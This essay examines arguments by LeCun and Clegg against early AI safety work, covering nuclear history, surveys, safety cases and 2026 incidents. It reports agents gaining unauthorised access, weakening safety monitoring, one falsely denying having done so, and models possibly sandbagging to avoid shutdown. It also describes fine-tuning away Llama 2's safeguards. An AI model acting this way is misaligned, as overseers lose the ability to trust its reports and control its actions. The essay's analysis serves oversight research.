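People who want safety work to start early often cite the history of nuclear energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". Most retellings shorten his sentence, which Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote in full in *Nuclear Fission*.

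The physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in The Times on 12 September. Later that day, while crossing a London street, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron makes an atom release more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. The first working chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, and the United States used atomic bombs less than three years later.

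Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. His colleagues were firing protons at atoms, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it released. Backreaction (2011) compares this to making antimatter at the particle physics laboratory CERN to fuel an engine. LeCun could likewise be right about language models, and somebody could still think of a better method soon.

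The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog Restricted Data, though, that Szilard's idea lacked its essential part, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until late 1938. Szilard's 1934 patent relied on reactions in beryllium and carbon, and on groups of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent at the time. But he adds that when news of fission came, Szilard didn't have to catch up, because he had already thought much of it through.

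In research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI, Katja Grace studied what Szilard's efforts achieved. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). Szilard had more success after the discovery of fission, when he persuaded many physicists not to publish sensitive results. That probably slowed the German bomb project, though it was far behind for other reasons. This is fairly good evidence for LeCun's view, since Szilard's work became much more useful once he knew what kind of reaction to worry about.

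After fission was discovered, physicists had very little time to prepare for nuclear weapons. Yet Badash and colleagues found that physicists in 1939 still saw a weapon as too distant to think through carefully, and assumed that the next generation would build it if anyone did. They were wrong by decades. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote.

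Looking only at famous cases like this one also leaves out the alarms that came to nothing. In 1903, for example, the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. In *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts looked for attempts to deal with a new kind of danger at least 15 years ahead, when most scientists were unconcerned and nobody could learn from results along the way. It lists four, all about nuclear weapons. Three are Szilard's, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells. That is a poor record for early action, but AI safety fits those search criteria less well than it did in 2016, because researchers can now test their ideas on working models and many leading scientists are worried.

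### Preparing for an unknown machine

In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio accepts much of what LeCun says about current systems, agreeing that they lack fundamental pieces and that new obstacles may appear. He says he used to think it was too early to worry, just as nobody could have written aviation safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence.

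That confidence looks excessive for something nobody has built. But Bengio's argument doesn't need a precise date. It needs only a real chance that the missing pieces turn up soon, and a very large loss if they do and nobody is ready. He splits the risk into four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic.
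- C: if A is true, someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend).
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D)

With invented values of 20% for A, 10% for B, 50% for C and 80% for D, the result is 2.2%. If A is only 2%, the result falls to 0.22%, which is still high for a disaster on that scale. The cat comparison is relevant only to A. LeCun's guardrails would lower C and his AI police would raise D, but neither is ready yet, so he can't count on them unless somebody develops them.

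People can also prepare without knowing the design. Bengio mentions rules on biological agents that apply regardless of the pathogen, and he suggests that governments could monitor AI development, test what systems can do, license developers and require them to report. He admits that regulators face the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows early on what harm a technology will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. He concludes that regulation should start gradually, because governments are slow.

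LeCun also objects to regulation for reasons other than timing. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", he said in the same Financial Times interview, quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accused rivals of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. That is a serious concern about licences, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. But the concern doesn't depend on how close human-level AI is, and it is no reason to put off safety research, which doesn't stop anyone from competing.

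### Sceptics who want safeguards

Many people doubt that today's AI is very capable without drawing LeCun's conclusion. Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models don't reason reliably, yet in May 2023 he asked the US Senate for safety reviews before companies release AI widely, like those for new medicines. Schneier doesn't think AI threatens human extinction, but he signed a statement that year calling for that risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He explained that he had paid more attention to the comparison than to the word "extinction".

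Surveys suggest that this combination of views is common. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, which is close to LeCun's view. But 77% also put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly. Still, 70% opposed stopping research on general intelligence until people could fully control the results.

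In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% wanted society to give higher priority to AI safety research, defined in the question as research aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond any reduction that comes from making the systems more capable. Those who did therefore wanted the kind of separate effort that LeCun considers unnecessary.

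The two surveys show that a large share of the field could agree with LeCun about the limits of current methods and still want safety work to start before anyone knows what will replace those methods. Neither survey can show who is right about the danger. The people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and both surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds about scaling.

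## When weakness shows that a model is safe to release

Nick Clegg's case for publishing Llama 2 was that this particular model was too weak to be dangerous. It didn't depend on how long human-level AI would take or on whether safety work could wait. This kind of argument can be good, and safety researchers have since worked out how to make it properly.

### What Clegg said about Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for businesses as well as researchers. The next morning, Clegg said on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's news programme, that many warnings about existential risk were about AI that can think for itself and reproduce itself, and that no such models existed yet. According to the Press Association's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023), he said "The models that we're open-sourcing are far, far, far short of that" and then called them "quite stupid".

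Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-chaired the British government's AI review, had told the BBC that she worried about how anyone would regulate open models. She asked whether the industry could regulate itself, and said that publishing open models was "a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". According to the BBC, he added that Llama 2 could not even generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon".

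Neither comparison is very good. Someone with a template for a nuclear bomb would still need to get the uranium or plutonium, which is the hardest part of making one. Clegg's reply has the same fault as the comparison with a cat, because it ranks unrelated abilities on a single scale. A model that can't draw pictures might still help someone make a biological weapon.

Clegg's main claim is better than that. It is narrower than LeCun's, because it concerns models that Meta had already built and that anyone could test. It was also true, as Llama 2 was nowhere near able to survive and copy itself without people. But a model far short of superintelligence can still be useful to someone planning a serious crime, so Clegg also needed evidence that Llama 2 could not help much with that.

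He gave several kinds of evidence, including an account of how the models work. Taylor quotes him as saying that they "act like great gigantic auto-fill tools" and have "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". This is weak evidence, because the description fits later models nearly as well. The models behind today's hacking agents also write one token at a time, so writing that way can't be what made Llama 2 harmless.

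Clegg also said that 350 people had spent several months "stress-testing" Meta's models. That is more relevant, though the number of testers doesn't show what they looked for or how hard they tried. Meta's paper on Llama 2 reports that the company tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and found only marginal effects. Outsiders could not easily check what the models had learned about such subjects. One academic, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, complained that Meta had not disclosed the training data.

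He told the BBC that Meta's models were safer than any others "which have been open-sourced". The Press Association's report turned this into the much broader claim that Llama 2 was safer than any language model on the internet. Even the narrower claim only compares Llama 2 with its rivals, and the safest of them could still be unsafe.

His other argument was that companies were already publishing models "all the time". This was probably his strongest point, because the harm from a release depends on what it adds to what people already have. Meta was partly responsible for what was already public, since its first LLaMA model had leaked within a week of its launch. The argument gets weaker as a model gets better, and fails for a model well ahead of everything already public. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had come to think that his company's earlier openness was "wrong" and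 "not wise", Taylor reports.

Clegg seems to have been right about Llama 2. More than three years later, nobody has traced a catastrophe to it. GPT-3.5, a model of roughly similar ability, solved none of the 360 planning problems on which the best models now match classical planners. But his argument was incomplete, and the gaps matter when companies use it for stronger models.

### How to argue from inability

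Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use to show that a catastrophe is unlikely:

- inability: the system can't cause one
- control: it could, but safeguards would stop it
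- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves well
- deference: much more powerful AI systems, which people have reason to trust, advise that it is safe

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines inability to mean that a system is too weak to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a poison therefore doesn't count as inability.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for hacking. In outline, the developer has to do five things.

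1. Name the harm, including who would cause it, how, and to whom. In their example, someone with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest harms, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. Choose test tasks that need the same abilities, and find out how people do on them. If the model lifts an untrained person to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, it fails.
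3. Test the model with serious effort to draw its abilities out. The testers try many different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of the task.
4. Leave a margin, so that a better technique discovered next year won't take the model over the threshold.
5. Watch for new kinds of attack after release, and redo the argument when anything important changes. The developer also needs a way to take the model offline quickly.

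The margin matters partly because tests are small. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in every 300 attempts. If testers try 100 times, there is a 72% chance that they never see it succeed:

(1 − 1/300)^100 ≈ 0.72

Someone who tried 1,000 times with the same model would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker can easily try again after failing, a clean test result is by itself only weak evidence that the model is safe.

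Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument can go wrong. Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly. A model might also underperform on purpose, for example to avoid a shutdown, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. The more ordinary problem is that testers may not try hard enough to get the model to do well. In *CheeseBench*, small changes to the set-up nearly tripled one model's success rate.

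Clegg's case for Llama 2 covers some of the five steps. He named two harms, biological weapons and AI that reproduces itself, and Meta tested the model extensively. But in this sort of testing, testers mostly look for bad answers, so much of it measures how well the model refuses, which is a safeguard, rather than what the model is unable to do. Clegg also didn't mention a margin, though in hindsight it was large. Meta could do little about the last step once it had published the weights.

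The cat comparison is a worse test of safety because it is based on an animal's abilities rather than a specific harm. Nobody chose the cat's four abilities by asking what an attack on a power grid or the release of a virus would require, so having or lacking them doesn't establish whether a system is dangerous.

### Why open weights need a stronger argument

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake by adding a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. It can't do this after publishing the weights, and Goemans and colleagues add that monitoring may not catch harmful use in time. A safety case for an open model therefore needs more foresight and has to stay valid for years.

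LeCun is right that developers can fine-tune models not to give dangerous answers, but anyone with the weights can reverse this with more fine-tuning. In October 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had undone Llama 2's safety training with a single graphics processor and less than $200.

Removing refusals only reveals abilities that the model already has, but retraining can also add new ones. For example, DeepSeek made R1 by training its existing model V3 to reason in writing, and R1 could add up far longer lists of numbers than V3 could when answering directly. Someone who had tested only V3 this way would have badly underestimated what it could do after retraining. DeepSeek did this retraining itself, but V3's weights were public, so others with enough computing power could have done the same.

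So before publishing a model, a company has to forecast what the most skilled and determined people could make of it over the following years, with better tools and cheaper chips. Clegg's argument seemed not to require such a forecast. The forecast was not difficult for Llama 2, because retraining can improve a weak model only to a limited extent, but it gets harder as the original model becomes more capable.

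Restricting release has drawbacks too. Open models let outsiders find faults, as LeCun told the Senate, and defenders of computer systems can use them as freely as attackers can. Attempts to keep weights private can also fail, as Meta's did when LLaMA leaked. These are reasons to accept some risk from open release, but they don't show that a given model is too weak to do harm.

### Harms that don't need a cat's abilities

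Cats are furthest ahead of AI in dealing with the physical world, but many harms require very little physical skill. Breaking into a computer requires understanding software, trying many approaches and keeping notes, all of which happens in text. When a harm requires physical work, such as growing a pathogen, a person can do that work while the model supplies the knowledge. The model doesn't need to understand how a cup falls off a table, but it does need to be right about biology, and the person still needs equipment and practice.

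Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Alcolea (2026), in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, thinks talk of models too dangerous to release is more marketing than reality, but still reports that companies such as Mozilla had tested the model and found it astonishing at cybersecurity, if not revolutionary.

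Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found less clear evidence that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. These findings are more modest than the most alarming accounts, but they still rule out an inability argument, because a developer could no longer claim that such a model was unable to help with serious hacking.

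LeCun responded that blocking an AI system because you think it is dangerous is medieval obscurantism. According to Alcolea, he also regards present models as a beefed-up version of the predictive text on a phone, unable to predict the world. Clegg made a similar comparison to auto-fill in 2023, and the argument has become weaker since then. "Predicting text" fits both a model that can barely plan and one that can exploit flaws in real software, so we can't use the description to tell them apart.

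LeCun has a better case about the drawbacks of secrecy. When one company decides who may use a powerful tool, the organisations it picks get an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders can't easily check its claims. Anthropic soon gave the public access to a model of the same class, launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In the terms used by Clymer and colleagues, the company had moved from withholding the model to relying on a control argument. It could do that only because it had kept the weights private, since anyone running the model on their own computers could have skipped the safeguards.

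### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. In June one of the agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News.

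None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. They matter here because the agents did things that Clegg's "quite stupid" models could not have done, and no one intended the harm.

LeCun replied that the agents did as they were asked in badly built test environments. He also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Others agree with at least part of this. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had named poor security as a main reason AI might do great harm.

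Incidents at Anthropic also support LeCun up to a point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was real. After finding these cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. So the incidents were rare, and a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four.

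A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, fits LeCun's explanation less well. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. LeCun could answer that this was also a bad design, and AISI has since changed its practice, but nobody had asked the model to act against bystanders.

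In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both its own weak security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is compatible with LeCun's statement that the agents did as they were asked, since an agent can pursue the task it was given and still be unsafe because it disregards everyone else.

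A bigger problem with using LeCun's reply to support open release is that if bad sandboxes caused the incidents, then such agents need good sandboxes to be safe. That is a control argument, and it may be sound for a company that runs its own models. But people who download a model choose their own sandbox or use none. Someone who accepts LeCun's explanation therefore can't also say that agents like these are too weak to need containing.

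LeCun warned at Brown University in April 2026 that agents which can't predict the results of their actions "might be dangerous", which implies that weakness can itself be a hazard. An agent with access to a company's files might delete them because it doesn't foresee the result. A more able agent would be less likely to make that mistake, but it would also be more useful to someone who wanted to destroy the files.

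The inability argument addresses only deliberate harm of this second kind. Accidents depend at least as much on what people connect the system to as on how capable it is. Llama 2 could do little damage by accident when it only wrote text for a person to read, but the same model would have been dangerous with the password to a bank account. Most such accidents would be small, and one could become a catastrophe only if somebody put a poor system in charge of something very important.

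### METR's review

Anthropic has made a careful version of the claim that today's AI is too weak to be catastrophic. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed several dangers from the models the company had in mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5. It rated the risk that misaligned models might cause a catastrophe by their own actions as low. The argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", though the report later lists as a limitation that these may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

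METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

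The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess about the level of present risk is fairly close to LeCun's view that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, but their reasoning is very different. METR assessed particular models on a particular date, and doubted the evidence that those models were well behaved. If limited abilities are what keep the risk low, the risk can rise as soon as abilities improve, so each improvement requires a new assessment.

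Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in its February 2026 report to "low" in its August report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the February report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development.

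METR looked at automated research again in November, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The inability argument relies on such a threshold for its margin, so the models may have left no margin.

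An inability argument also needs tests that the model fails, and these are running out. rud.is reports that the best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that the models now score near the top. Once a model passes every test, the developer has to build harder ones or rely on another kind of argument, such as one based on safeguards. But safeguards can fail too. The same report disclosed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed.

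METR's conclusion was also out of date almost as soon as it appeared. It covers the models of mid-July, and on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch's capabilities index. The conclusion doesn't apply to open models either, because Anthropic can monitor how people use its models and withdraw them, while developers of open models can't.

### What Meta has released since

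Clegg kept to his view for the rest of 2023. Hogg (2023) reports in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that before the Bletchley Park summit that November, Clegg compared fears about AI to past "moral panic" over video games, radio and the bicycle. He also recalled predictions that automation would leave no truck drivers by then, when America had a shortage of them. He had "strongly agreed" in July that AI needed regulation, but now he warned against regulating it too early. He did not name an ability that would lead Meta to keep a model closed either time.

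Meta gave a partial answer in February 2025, when its Frontier AI Framework said the company would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack unless Meta could first reduce the risk. This is much closer to the inability argument, because the test is the harm a model could help cause.

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay in favour of open models. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports his warning that everyone else will be worse off if a few people, businesses or governments, or "AI itself", control superintelligence. He wants advanced AI to be "broadly distributed". Clegg had defended open release by saying the models were weak, but Zuckerberg's case for it gets stronger as models become more powerful, because it then matters more who controls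 them. His argument is therefore no reassurance about what people might do with a strong open model.

Meta's releases have been more cautious than the essay. Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model Meta released that day, was small enough to run on a personal computer, and the company planned to release more open-weight models soon, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). When Meta released the more capable Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

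On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it described as the most capable American open-weight model so far. 界面新闻's *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026) reports that Meta says the model is weaker than Muse Wonder, which it introduced three days earlier and kept closed. IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said the company would not open its strongest models but would keep publishing good ones.

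Safety may not be Meta's main reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model also has commercial reasons to do so. But Muse Wonder is not among the strongest models. In November, Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Meta now keeps a model closed even when it is far short of the superintelligence with which Clegg compared Llama 2.
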